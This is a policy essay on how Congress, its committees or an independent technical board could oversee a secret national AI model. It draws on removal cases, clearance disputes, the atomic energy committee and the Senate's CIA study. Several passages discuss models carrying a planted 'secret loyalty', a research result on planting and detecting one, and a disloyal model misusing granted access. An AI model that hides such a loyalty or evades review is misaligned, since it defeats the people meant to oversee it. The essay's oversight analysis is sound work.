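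That suggestion has little legal force. The panel was guessing at what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, which the Supreme Court has since overruled, and neither of the boards before the panel was advisory. But Roberts wrote nearly the same thing in *Slaughter*, that an agency with "no part of the executive power" need not fall under the president's removal power, so an advisory reviewer would now cite that opinion. The reviewer still couldn't be sure of winning, and might be out of office while it waited for a ruling. That happened to two members of the largely advisory privacy board, whose reinstatement the D.C. Circuit suspended in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025).

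Congress would also have to avoid adding a binding power to the body's advisory role. If the program needed an adviser's signature to receive its money, a court would probably treat her as an official who decides whether a deployment happens, regardless of her title in the statute.

### A reviewer inside Congress's own branch

Congress can protect its own officials well, as it does at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The comptroller general, who runs the office, serves a single 15-year term. The president chooses him, with the Senate's consent, after congressional leaders recommend names. Only impeachment or a joint resolution can remove him, and the resolution must be based on one of a few grounds, such as inefficiency or a felony. If he leaves and has no deputy, a person he named in advance takes over, so a president can't appoint a temporary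 replacement.

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't remove an officer who executes the laws, except by impeachment. The case concerned a 1985 law meant to shrink the federal deficit automatically. The comptroller general, whom Congress can remove, would review the estimates and report how much each program had to lose, and the president then had to order exactly those cuts. The Court struck this down by seven votes to two because deciding which cuts the law required was executing it.

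The majority thought the mere possibility of removal made the comptroller general subservient to Congress, although Congress had never removed one. Justice Byron White also pointed out in dissent that the president could veto a joint resolution removing one.

Under *Bowsher*, Congress can't forbid spending on a deployment until its own auditor certifies the model as safe, even if it says the auditor is only reporting a fact. The deficit report in that case was also a finding of fact on its face, but the president had to obey it. If Congress gave up its power to remove the auditor, he would still be executing the law, and *Slaughter* would then let the president fire him. So a reviewer in Congress's branch can inspect the model and raise an alarm, but must leave it to others to stop the deployment.

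Even that protection depends on keeping the president out of the chain of appointment. On May 8, 2025, Trump fired the librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden. The next day the US Copyright Office, which is part of the Library, released a draft report that questioned some AI companies' use of copyrighted works for training. A day later the White House dismissed the office's head, Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter, by email. By law the librarian appoints the register. Trump named Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, as acting librarian, and the administration relied partly on that appointment to defend Perlmutter's dismissal.

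Perlmutter sued and lost her first request to return to work. In September 2025 a divided D.C. Circuit let her resume her duties during her appeal. The majority thought firing an adviser to Congress over advice she had given it was different in kind from that year's other dismissals. The administration replied that the office also regulates copyright, which is executive work. The Congressional Research Service reported in July 2026 that, after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court had refused to suspend the order protecting her but had said it was not ruling on the merits. She was therefore still in office that month, but the courts had not finally decided whether she could legally stay.

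To make a reviewer of AI models less vulnerable to the president, Congress should appoint it directly, place it under no one the president can replace, and give it no role in writing regulations.

### What a notice requirement achieved

Congress could also let the president dismiss a reviewer but require him to explain why first. It has tried this with inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal departments. Since 2008, a president has had to give Congress his reasons 30 days before removing an inspector general.

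In April 2020 Trump gave this notice for Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who had told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint against Trump. Trump put Atkinson on leave the same day, so Atkinson could not work during the 30-day notice period. In 2022 Congress restricted the use of leave during that period and began to require detailed reasons specific to each case.

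On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, with immediate effect. The emails cited "changing priorities", and Congress did not receive the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons that the law requires. Eight of the inspectors sued. In September, Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had plainly broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them because he could give the notice and fire them again a month later.

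The notice requirement thus led to a finding of illegality eight months after the event but did not extend inspection by even a day. A longer notice period would have the same weakness. Notice would work better if an automatic consequence depended on it. For example, the law could suspend every pending approval from the day a reviewer leaves office until 30 days after Congress receives the reasons, so that a president who skipped the notice would prolong the delay to his own program.

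### Disabling a reviewer without firing anyone

A reviewer who keeps her job can still lose her clearance, and the courts give her little help. The Navy denied Thomas Egan, a worker at a submarine base, a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, and then dismissed him. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could check whether the Navy had followed the proper steps, but not whether its security judgement was right. The Court traced control over secrets to the president's role as commander-in-chief, so he has that power even without a statute. It said judges stay out of such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

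Some judges have since found limits on the president's power over clearances. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by lawyers at several firms that had opposed him or employed his critics. Four trial judges struck down the orders against four of the firms, and the government appealed. That December Judge Amir Ali blocked the revocation of the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Ali thought the government had punished Zaid for his work without individually reviewing whether he was a risk. But he left the government free to withdraw the clearance for other reasons through the normal process.

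These rulings would help a reviewer whom the president had openly punished, but they would help much less if a security officer opened an ordinary investigation and suspended her access until it ended. The government can also revoke many clearances at once. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that she was revoking the clearances of 37 current and former officials, including Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the National Security Agency.

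*Egan* at least leaves room for Congress to legislate. A statute could give reviewers access by virtue of their office, list the only grounds for suspending it and require a judge to approve any suspension within days. Nobody knows whether the Court would enforce such a law against a president who said a reviewer was a spy. Congress could also provide substitutes it had already vetted, so that suspending one reviewer would not stop the review.

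Congress can protect a reviewer's funding more easily. On October 1, 2025, the White House budget office cut off funds to the council that supports inspectors general across the government, and several of their websites went offline. The office released part of the money after two Republican senators objected. Congress could exempt a reviewer's funds from the budget office's control and provide them several years in advance. The reviewer should also own its chips, because it can suddenly lose computing power borrowed from the program.

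Vacancies can damage a board as much as losing its budget. From January 2017 to March 2022, the Merit Systems Protection Board had too few members to decide appeals, and nearly 3,800 cases piled up, even though no president had fired anyone to cause the shortage. In 2025, the dismissals of Wilcox and Harris left both their boards without a quorum, the minimum number of members needed to act.

A president can also target the reviewer's staff. In his *Slaughter* opinion, Gorsuch noted that civil service protection doesn't cover certain confidential or policy-making jobs, and that presidents can gain control by moving more jobs into that category. A manager can also end a tester's work on the model without firing her, by assigning her to another one. If she is fired, a court victory may come too late to get her job back. Bednar describes a case in which Judge William Alsup found that the administration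 had illegally fired thousands of recently hired workers, but didn't reinstate them because many had taken other jobs and some of their posts no longer existed.

Fear of retaliation can silence people even when nobody has threatened them. Bednar cites a recent survey in which 22.5% of federal employees felt confident that they could report a suspected violation of the law without retaliation, down from 72% in a similar survey in 2024. The surveys weren't identical, so part of the drop may come from differences in method. Still, a reviewer that relies on private interviews with the program's engineers should expect many of them to say little.

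### What Congress can still do

*Slaughter* limits what Congress can do about dismissals but has much less bearing on how an agency must make its decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies. The paper lists quorums, supermajority votes and Senate confirmation among the tools that remain. For a national model, Congress could combine these tools so that the president would gain nothing by firing a reviewer.

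Whether a president could secure approval by firing members would depend partly on how the voting rule is worded. Suppose a board has five seats, no more than three of them held by one party, and a model may run only if four-fifths of the members in office approve it. A president could fire the two members from the other party, and the remaining three could then approve the model. If the law instead required four votes regardless of vacancies, the same firings would leave the board unable to approve anything. As with seats left empty, this protection works only where deployment without approval is illegal.

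The president would then need the Senate to confirm replacements. Roberts expressly accepted this check, writing that the Senate decides whether to confirm the people a president would prefer to work with. A board is also harder to take over than an office with one head. The law on temporary appointments lets presidents fill many senior posts with acting officials, but it excludes the members of most independent boards. Congress should state that exclusion in the new law to prevent a dispute over whether it covers the reviewer.

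The Congressional Research Service warns, however, that such rules could leave an agency slow or unable to act. If two senators quarrel over a nominee, or one member falls ill, a sound model might stay off during a crisis. A minority member could also demand favours in return for her vote. The deadline proposed earlier, after which a court would decide, would limit this damage and stop a president from using a vacancy he had created as an excuse for avoiding review.

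Congress has the most bargaining power before the program exists. Gorsuch observed that once an agency has a power, Congress may need a two-thirds majority in both Houses to take it back, since the president would probably veto the attempt. Congress should therefore put the voting rule, the protected funding and the access rights in the act that authorises the model.

A court might still strike down the members' protection from removal. In earlier removal cases, the Supreme Court struck down the protection and left the agency's powers in place. If it did this to a reviewer of a national model, the president would gain control of a body whose approval still looked independent, which may be worse than having no reviewer. The clause suggested earlier ends permission to deploy if the consent requirement is struck down. Congress can prevent this outcome by making the clause also apply if the members'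 protection is struck down. The Court has decided what remains of a law by asking what Congress would have wanted, so a clear answer in the text should carry a lot of weight.

Even a well-drafted law would depend on senators to apply it. If 51 of them would confirm anyone the president nominated, he could dismiss the whole board and install an obedient one within weeks.

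## Could congressional committees do it?

A president can't dismiss members of Congress, and they don't need clearances that he could revoke. Their election is enough, though officials may still decide that a member has no need to know a particular secret. Congress also writes the laws and budgets that any secret program depends on. Its committees already oversee such programs, but none has yet had to examine anything like a classified frontier model.

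### What committees can demand now

The House and the Senate each set up an intelligence committee in the 1970s. By law, intelligence agencies must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" and give them any material they request, with due regard for protecting exceptionally sensitive secrets. Pentagon programs report mainly to the Armed Services committees and to the members who write the defence budget. If a president chose which department ran a national model, that choice would also determine which committees oversaw it.

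The president might also be able to leave out most of the committees' members. In extraordinary circumstances, the law lets him limit notice of covert actions (operations abroad that hide the American role) to eight people: the two parties' leaders in each House and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. The defence secretary can similarly limit reports on the most secret Pentagon programs to the senior members of the defence committees.

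The eight leaders usually can't consult their staff. In 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't evaluate it without advice. A leader who heard in one meeting that a model had passed its tests would have the same problem.

Committee staff need clearances, and executive agencies run the background checks, so a president could block a committee's experts much as he could block any other reviewer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has more staff than any committee and regularly evaluates weapons programs. But it can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The Justice Department has also long argued that overseeing intelligence is the intelligence committees' job, not the GAO's.

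| Body | Could it lawfully demand the weights today? | What would need a new statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence or Armed Services committee | Yes, by subpoena | Deadlines, computing power and a right to run tests on the program's site |
| The eight leaders | Not as a group | A ban on limiting notice about a national model to them |
| Committee staff | Only on the committee's behalf | Access of their own, and protection for their clearances |
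| GAO | Perhaps, if the program isn't an intelligence activity | Access to intelligence programs and a right to sue for it |

A subpoena can cover any existing file, including the model's weights. But if officials refuse, the committee has to rely on the Justice Department to prosecute them or on a court to order them to comply. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and didn't question him until June 2021, after a new administration agreed to a settlement. A subpoena also can't make the program lend the committee its chips or sign its checkpoints as it creates them. Even if the program handed over the weights, Congress has no building where it could run them safely.

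### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once had a much stronger committee for a secret technology. In 1946 it put atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a joint committee of nine members from each House to oversee the commission. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the joint committee as perhaps the most powerful in the history of Congress.

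All bills on atomic energy went to this one committee. The Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's atomic work. The committee guarded what it learned, even from other members of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but he learned how many atomic weapons the military had and where it kept them only after joining the joint committee in 1971.

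The committee averaged about 20 staff, while a 1946 law limited most congressional committees to ten. It also got information early enough to use it. From 1951 the Commission had to notify the committee at least 30 days before sharing restricted data with another country, and Congress later extended this requirement to other decisions. From 1955 the committee wrote a yearly bill authorising some of the Commission's programs, which gave it something to bargain with.

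The committee could also oppose the Commission. In the mid-1950s the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld some information on the grounds that he was also President Eisenhower's confidential adviser. Senator Clinton Anderson led the opposition to him, and in 1958 Strauss turned down another term. His successor won the committee's approval only after assuring it that he shared its view of how to run the Commission.

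But the committee wanted the program to grow. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied its first 15 years, thought its essential feature was a "positive sense of mission". Observers credit it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals. In its early years it generally defended the Commission against critics elsewhere in Congress. Symington was shocked by how closely it worked with the Commission and the Pentagon, and by how much Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear submarine program, influenced the committee. Craig Hosmer, another member, complained in 1960 that the line between the committee's decisions and the Commission's was blurred.

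By the early 1970s the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had spent two decades promoting nuclear power plants, and more people were asking whether they were safe. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress had already abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because the agency both promoted and regulated atomic power. House Democrats stripped the joint committee of its power in January 1977, and Congress abolished it that August.

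A joint committee on AI could likewise see everything and use what it saw to demand faster progress, especially if its members had joined to help beat China. It would probably still act against a director who was plotting for himself, but it would be reluctant to hold back a promising model over an odd test result. Congress could reduce this risk by assigning inspections to members who had no part in setting the program's goals or budget.

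The old joint committee's legal wording also mattered less than it seems. Congress reused the exact phrase "fully and currently informed" when it created the intelligence committees, yet in 2004 the 9/11 Commission called their oversight "dysfunctional". The Congressional Research Service suggests that the joint committee owed much of its power to forceful members and an executive branch that seldom resisted. The committee also relied on a kind of legislative veto that the Supreme Court later held unconstitutional in *Chadha*.

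### The Senate study on the CIA's computers

The Senate intelligence committee had that same right to information when the CIA began its detention and interrogation program in 2002. Only the committee's chairman and vice chairman knew about the program until September 2006, when the other members heard of it a few hours before President Bush told the public. Feinstein (2014) described what happened next in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, a speech she gave as the committee's chairwoman.

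In December 2007 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some interrogations. The agency's director assured the Senate Intelligence Committee that written cables recorded the same events, and he let its staff read them. Two staff members spent nights and weekends reading thousands of cables. By early 2009 they had found that the interrogations were far harsher than the CIA had told the committee. On March 5, 2009, the committee voted 14 to 1 to review the whole program.

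The committee wanted the documents in its own offices. The CIA's new director, Leon Panetta, instead offered a site in northern Virginia, with a separate computer network that the CIA would provide and maintain. Feinstein understood that the only CIA staff with access to the committee's part of the network would be technicians, who would not share what they saw. But the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015), written by a board that a later CIA director convened, found that nobody had signed a final agreement on access.

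The CIA paid contractors to read all 6.2 million pages, more than once, before Senate staff could see them. The pages arrived without an index. In February 2010 CIA personnel removed about 870 documents or pages that the committee already had, and in May they removed about 50 more. According to Feinstein, the CIA first denied this, then blamed its contractors, then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. The CIA's board gave a more innocent explanation. It said that someone had added the documents before lawyers checked whether the president could withhold them, and that most were later put back.

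Also in 2010, Senate staff found drafts of an internal CIA summary that acknowledged serious wrongdoing. Most of these drafts later disappeared from the staff's computers too. The committee approved its 6,300-page study in December 2012. In June 2013, the CIA responded by disputing findings it had accepted in its own internal summary, so the staff took a printed part of that summary to a Senate safe.

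CIA lawyers suspected that the Senate majority staff had broken into the agency's side of the network. Between January 9 and 12, 2014, technicians acting for the lawyers entered the staff's drive three times. CIA Director John Brennan ordered the inquiry to stop on January 14 and told Feinstein about it the next day. The agency's security office nevertheless ran a keyword search of all the staff's emails on the network and read some of them. In February, the CIA's acting general counsel reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime.

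The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) concluded that two lawyers and three technicians had improperly accessed the drive or caused others to do so. It found no factual support for the accusation against the Senate staff, and said the technicians had shown "a lack of candor" in interviews. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side. PBS News reported that Brennan apologised to Feinstein and the committee's senior Republican. But according to The Verge, the CIA's board later decided that the five had "acted reasonably" because the network had no clear rules. Users had seen a warning at every login to expect no privacy.

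The committee finished its study, and two people with access to raw records had been enough to discover that the official account was wrong, which is encouraging for a small technical staff. But the full study took three years and nine months, and the program it examined had ended before the committee voted to begin.

A reviewer working at the AI program's site could run into all of these problems. The reviewer should own its machines and keep a signed list of everything it receives, so that it can prove that a file has gone missing. Congress should also make it a crime for the program's staff to enter the reviewer's drives. Staff who suspected a security breach would have to ask a judge or another outsider to investigate.

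### O'Keefe's proposal

The interrogation study could embarrass the CIA but couldn't have stopped the agency. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress approve the government's riskiest uses of AI before they begin, and compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If one AI system could do the work of a whole department, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head.

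1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", functions in which abuse would be especially dangerous and hard to remedy. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
2. A statute bans AI in those functions unless Congress has specifically authorised it. Narrow AI systems are exempt, and so are testing and development. Federal employees who wilfully break the ban, and vendors who wilfully help them, face civil and criminal penalties.
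3. Agencies build and test prototypes with a generous budget, and brief the relevant committees as they go.
4. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal for one deployment. It describes the system, its test results and safeguards, who may use it and for what, and which later changes are allowed.
5. The two branches negotiate, and Congress passes an ordinary law approving that deployment. The law can include an expiry date, reporting duties and a clause that cancels the approval if the agency breaks the conditions.
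6. Congress checks that the agency stays within the approval. The ban still applies to every other system.

Congress would need experts to judge such proposals. The Office of Technology Assessment studied new technologies for Congress from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. O'Keefe proposes a successor, the Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO). Most of its staff would belong to either a majority or a minority team, so that each party had advisers it trusted, and some would be nonpartisan and shared. The majority team would get more money, but the minority's share would be protected. CAIRO would have cleared staff and secure computers for classified proposals, and members of Congress could try out prototypes there.

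He argues that Congress shouldn't depend on executive bodies such as the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Six months later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, since renamed, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

For a national model, the exemption for testing and development leaves a gap, because the program could describe its internal use of an unapproved model as development. O'Keefe recognises that agencies could abuse the exemption and wants Congress to define it carefully. The rule on first internal use suggested earlier would close the gap. Congress would also have to add foreign military and cyber operations to his list.

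Secrecy is an obstacle, but Congress already has a way to legislate on classified matters. It attaches classified annexes to its intelligence bills, and members can read them in a secure room. The public law could approve a model by citing its hash, and the annex could describe what the model does.

### Gridlock

Under O'Keefe's default ban, inaction by Congress would block the president, whereas with arms sales it helps him. Opponents would need only 41 senators to keep a model switched off, as long as the Senate keeps its rule that ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes.

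The same rule could keep a sound model switched off for months. A program that made a dozen major decisions a year would need a dozen new laws, and Congress has struggled to legislate on AI at all. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of representatives was still urging House leaders to respond to recent "warning shots", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026).

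O'Keefe calls the worry about gridlock reasonable. He replies that automating the executive branch without closer oversight would be disastrous, and that early Congresses decided details as small as soldiers' daily rations. These are good reasons for Congress to take on the job, but they don't show that it can do it quickly. Congress could act faster if one approval covered a family of models and a technical reviewer checked the smaller updates. The law could also guarantee a vote in both Houses within 30 days of a complete proposal, although either House could later change its own procedures.

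Rushing is also risky, because party leaders could put the approval into a large must-pass bill, as the House did with Harrigan's amendment. This would satisfy the ban even if hardly anyone had read the approval. Congress should therefore adopt a rule requiring a separate, recorded vote on each model.

### Expertise

Congress leaves its own use of AI to its hundreds of offices, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Senate's 2025 spending bill would have given most of Congress's expert agencies less than they requested, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate appropriators reject House cuts to congressional funding for Capitol Hill operations* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office, for example, asked for $77.7 million and would have received $71.4 million.

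CAIRO would be a big improvement, but O'Keefe expects it to rely heavily on tests by outsiders and the executive branch, and to check whether those tests were sound. That may be enough to catch an ordinary fault but not a secret loyalty, because the people who planted the loyalty may also have chosen the tests. CAIRO would need the weights, the training records and enough chips to run its own audits. A first team of 20, the size of the atomic energy committee's staff, might be reasonable, but it would have to include people whom AI companies pay far more than Congress does.

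Members wouldn't need to understand the audits in detail, since they already vote on submarines they couldn't design. They would need advisers who could tell them plainly whether the program had answered every question. The split between majority and minority teams could help. If both teams reported the same problem, members would find it hard to dismiss as party politics. If the teams disagreed, members would at least know which test result to ask about. But a team that owes its jobs to one party may find what that party wants.

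### A majority loyal to the president

A president whose party controlled both houses of Congress might get any model approved. The Senate's 60-vote rule would give the minority some protection, but a simple majority of senators can change how the Senate applies it. The majority could also repeal the ban if the president signed the repeal.

Under such a majority, the minority's access would matter most. A committee's chair usually controls its subpoenas and schedule, so minority members often can't demand documents alone. The statute should give CAIRO's minority team the same access to the weights and records as the majority's, and let it send a classified report to every member without the chair's permission. The minority team couldn't stop the vote, but members who approved a disloyal model couldn't later claim that nobody had warned them. If just three or four members of the majority could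 defeat the approval, such a report might change the result.

### The new Congress and OpenAI's offer

In January 2027 Democrats take control of both Houses under a Republican president, so a majority loyal to him is not the main worry for at least two years. Their committee chairs can then issue subpoenas, hold closed hearings and refuse to fund a national model that has no outside inspection. Each House can also hire technical staff or set up a special committee under its own rules, without the president's signature.

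A default ban or a permanent CAIRO with legal rights of access would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both Houses. Democrats could put them into a defence bill that he wants to sign. A committee without a statutory basis would be in a weaker position. A 1975 Congressional Research Service memorandum suggested that the Atomic Energy Commission might have ignored its duty to inform the joint committee if that duty had come only from a resolution.

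OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 18, 2026) promises $5 million in training, technical support and product credits to bodies that oversee governments' use of AI. OpenAI also plans to test tools that let reviewers examine the records of a decision made with AI's help, including what the system received, what it produced and which tools it used. Reviewers would keep control of their evidence and findings, and the review tools would work with other companies' models "where feasible".

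Such tools could save an overseer a lot of reading. But OpenAI sells AI to the Pentagon, as *Our agreement with the Department of War* sets out, so it would be supplying tools to the people who oversee its own customer. Credits also tend to turn recipients into paying customers. ChatGPT already accounted for $100,580 of the $113,740 in identifiable House office spending on AI vendors in the year to March 2026, according to a CNBC analysis reported by Quartz (2026). Those figures exclude free accounts and AI features in other software.

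The offer covers records of how a government uses AI, and doesn't mention access to weights or training data. That makes it more useful for finding a misused model than for finding a disloyal one. If the government built its national model from OpenAI's technology, or took over the company, a reviewer using OpenAI's tools would be checking the program with a model closely related to the program's own. Congress could accept the training and still buy its audit tools from several suppliers.

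### Access, blocking power and removal

Committees have a strong legal claim to access and can demand the model's weights today, but they have nowhere to run them, few people who could study them and no quick way to overcome a refusal. A statute and a well-equipped CAIRO could fix most of these problems.

A committee has no blocking power of its own, but it can delay funding or nominations. The full Congress can pass a ban in advance that only another law can lift. Such a ban would be among the strongest legal checks available, but legislation would be too slow to keep up with frequent updates, and the ban would still depend on officials obeying it.

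Members are safer from the president than any official he appoints, but their party leaders can remove them from their posts. In January 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson removed Mike Turner, a fellow Republican, as chair of the House intelligence committee. Turner said Johnson had cited concerns from Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home in Florida, while Johnson said the decision was the House's. A president with a friendly Speaker may be able to have an inconvenient chair removed within a day. He would have more trouble with minority staff whose access came from a statute, because revoking that access would require a public vote.

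## Could an independent technical board do it?

A five-member board of experts could understand an audit without advisers to explain it, and could decide on a model update much faster than Congress can pass a law. But a president would nominate the board's members and could probably dismiss them, whereas voters elect members of Congress. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse designed a board of this kind in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, for a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). She takes no position on whether it should.

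### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

Civilians would lead the board despite the model's military importance, and the board's technical experts would have full votes. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on nuclear energy during the Manhattan Project. Four physicists advised it, but they weren't full members and the committee didn't have to follow their advice. An act of Congress would make the new board's decisions binding.

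At fixed checkpoints, the project's technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. If they couldn't make that argument, the project would go no further. American nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

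The first two columns below give the four checkpoints she suggests. She doesn't discuss secret loyalties, so the third column adds what a board would need in order to look for them.

| Checkpoint | What the board decides | What it would need to look for a secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Whether the planned training run may start | The training text, the filters, the code and any earlier model that wrote some of the text |
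| After pretraining | Whether fine-tuning and other later training may begin | A signed checkpoint, and the data and graders planned for the next stage |
| Before internal deployment | Which uses inside the project are allowed, if any | The finished weights, copies to fine-tune and the records of every stage |
| Before new permissions | Whether the model may reach more systems, data or computing power | The prompts, tools and adapters, and logs of what the model has done so far |

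A refusal costs least before pretraining, because the program hasn't yet spent heavily on the run. The board would also see the training data before the model is trained on it. When Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty in models, a sample of the training data exposed it, while questioning the finished models mostly failed to.

Passing a checkpoint would take a supermajority. For other decisions, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a simple majority when the risk is low and the step is reversible, such as approving a new test method. Steps that may be irreversible, such as restarting training after a pause, would need a supermajority. The program would have an incentive to call every step reversible. It could say this about giving a model network access, because it can withdraw the access at any time, but that would not undo what a disloyal model had already done with it. Congress, not the program,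 should therefore list the decisions that need a supermajority.

Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run immediately. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume. The president could order a halt too.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. This is a serious political problem for her board, because applying its standard strictly might stop the project within months. A president who thought China was catching up would then have an ordinary, defensible reason to want new members.

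### Dismissal, access and scope

The president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them, as with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. At the safety board, no more than three of the five members may belong to one party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose. Hastings-Woodhouse would borrow this process but doesn't mention dismissal. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss her board's members at will, even if Congress wrote protections into the law, because the board's decisions would bind the program.

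She would give the board "the same level of access to datacenters, information and personnel as onsite contractors". But contractors' access depends on their jobs. One may train the model while another repairs the cooling system, and neither necessarily has access to the weights. The program also decides what each contractor needs to know, so it could restrict the board by tightening its rules for contractors. The board would have no explicit right to run its own tests. It would read safety cases written by the project's teams, with help from an audit team and a risk-monitoring team that also belong to the project. If the director had ordered a secret loyalty, he would have some control over all that evidence.

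The board's remit is also narrow. It would judge technical safety but not strategic uses of the model, because Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't want to concentrate too much power in five people. Her paper mostly leaves out the danger of concentrated power, though she does ask a separate planning division to prepare for an attempted coup by insiders. Under these rules, a board might approve a model that was fully controllable but loyal to one person. The program's lawyers could argue that whom a model obeys is a strategic question. Congress could prevent this by defining a hidden loyalty as a safety failure and requiring every safety case to include evidence against one.

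### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The United States already has a board whose members hold clearances and examine secret programs, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Congress created it in 2004, on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation, and made it an independent agency in 2007. It has five seats with six-year terms, and no party may hold more than three. It checks whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy and civil liberties. Agencies must give it the records it needs, including classified ones, but it can't order them to do anything.

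Its best-known inquiry concerned the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In January 2014 three of the five members concluded that the program lacked an adequate legal basis. Officials had defended it as valuable, but the members found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, pushed by public anger and a court ruling as well as the board's findings. A few cleared outsiders had read the files and contradicted the official account, much as the Senate's staff did with the CIA.

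But the board began that inquiry only after Edward Snowden leaked the program to the press. A secret loyalty might never leak, so a technical board would need a duty to inspect every model, not just those that cause a scandal. The privacy board has also had less success when Congress disagreed with it. In 2023 a three-member majority wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' communications in data collected under Section 702, a law that authorises surveillance of foreigners abroad. Congress renewed the law in April 2024 without that requirement.

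Since 2015, the board's statute has also given it no right to information about covert actions. A president could hide a national model's operations abroad by labeling them covert actions, so a law creating a technical board should not include this exception.

#### The firings of January 2025

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two Democratic members of the privacy board, telling them to resign within two days or lose their jobs. Trump had nominated both men in 2018. They refused, and he dismissed them along with a third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who didn't join their lawsuit, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). One Republican member remained.

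The board needs three members for a quorum. Without a quorum, it can't open new inquiries or issue reports as a board, though its staff can continue work that the members had already approved. In their complaint, LeBlanc and Felten alleged that the whole purpose of the firings was to disable the board in this way, because the White House wanted to stop Congress and the public from learning how it treated privacy. The board lost its quorum 15 months before Section 702 was next due to expire, when Congress would have had the most use for its advice.

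The European Commission had cited the board's oversight in 2023, when it allowed companies to send Europeans' personal data to the United States. An American president therefore had a commercial reason to keep the board working, but that incentive didn't protect its members. The board had also lacked a quorum for most of 2017 and 2018 because too many of its seats were empty.

#### The *LeBlanc* case

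The privacy board's statute doesn't say when a president may dismiss a member. On May 21, 2025, Judge Reggie Walton held that Congress had implied some protection from dismissal by making the board independent, and he ordered the government to treat both men as members. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes him as writing that they would otherwise be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee.

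His order lasted about six weeks, until a panel of the D.C. Circuit suspended it on July 1 while the government appealed. The panel reasoned that senior officers serve at the president's pleasure unless a statute clearly limits his power to remove them, and it found no such limit in this statute. It also thought that forcing a president to work with people he had dismissed would irreparably harm his control of the executive branch. On July 18 the full court declined to reconsider. In October the court took the case off its calendar until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

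The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling for the president in *Slaughter* didn't end the privacy board's case. On November 13, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the court in that case to side with the fired members. Four days later, a D.C. Circuit panel weighed the administration's bid to remove members of two obscure boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026). So the lower courts were still working out how far *Slaughter* reaches.

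The delay has already ended Felten's chance of returning to his seat. His term ended in January 2025, and the law let him stay for at most one more year, so his right to the seat ran out five months before *Slaughter*. LeBlanc could still get his seat back because his term lasts until January 2028, but one reinstated member isn't enough for a quorum of three.

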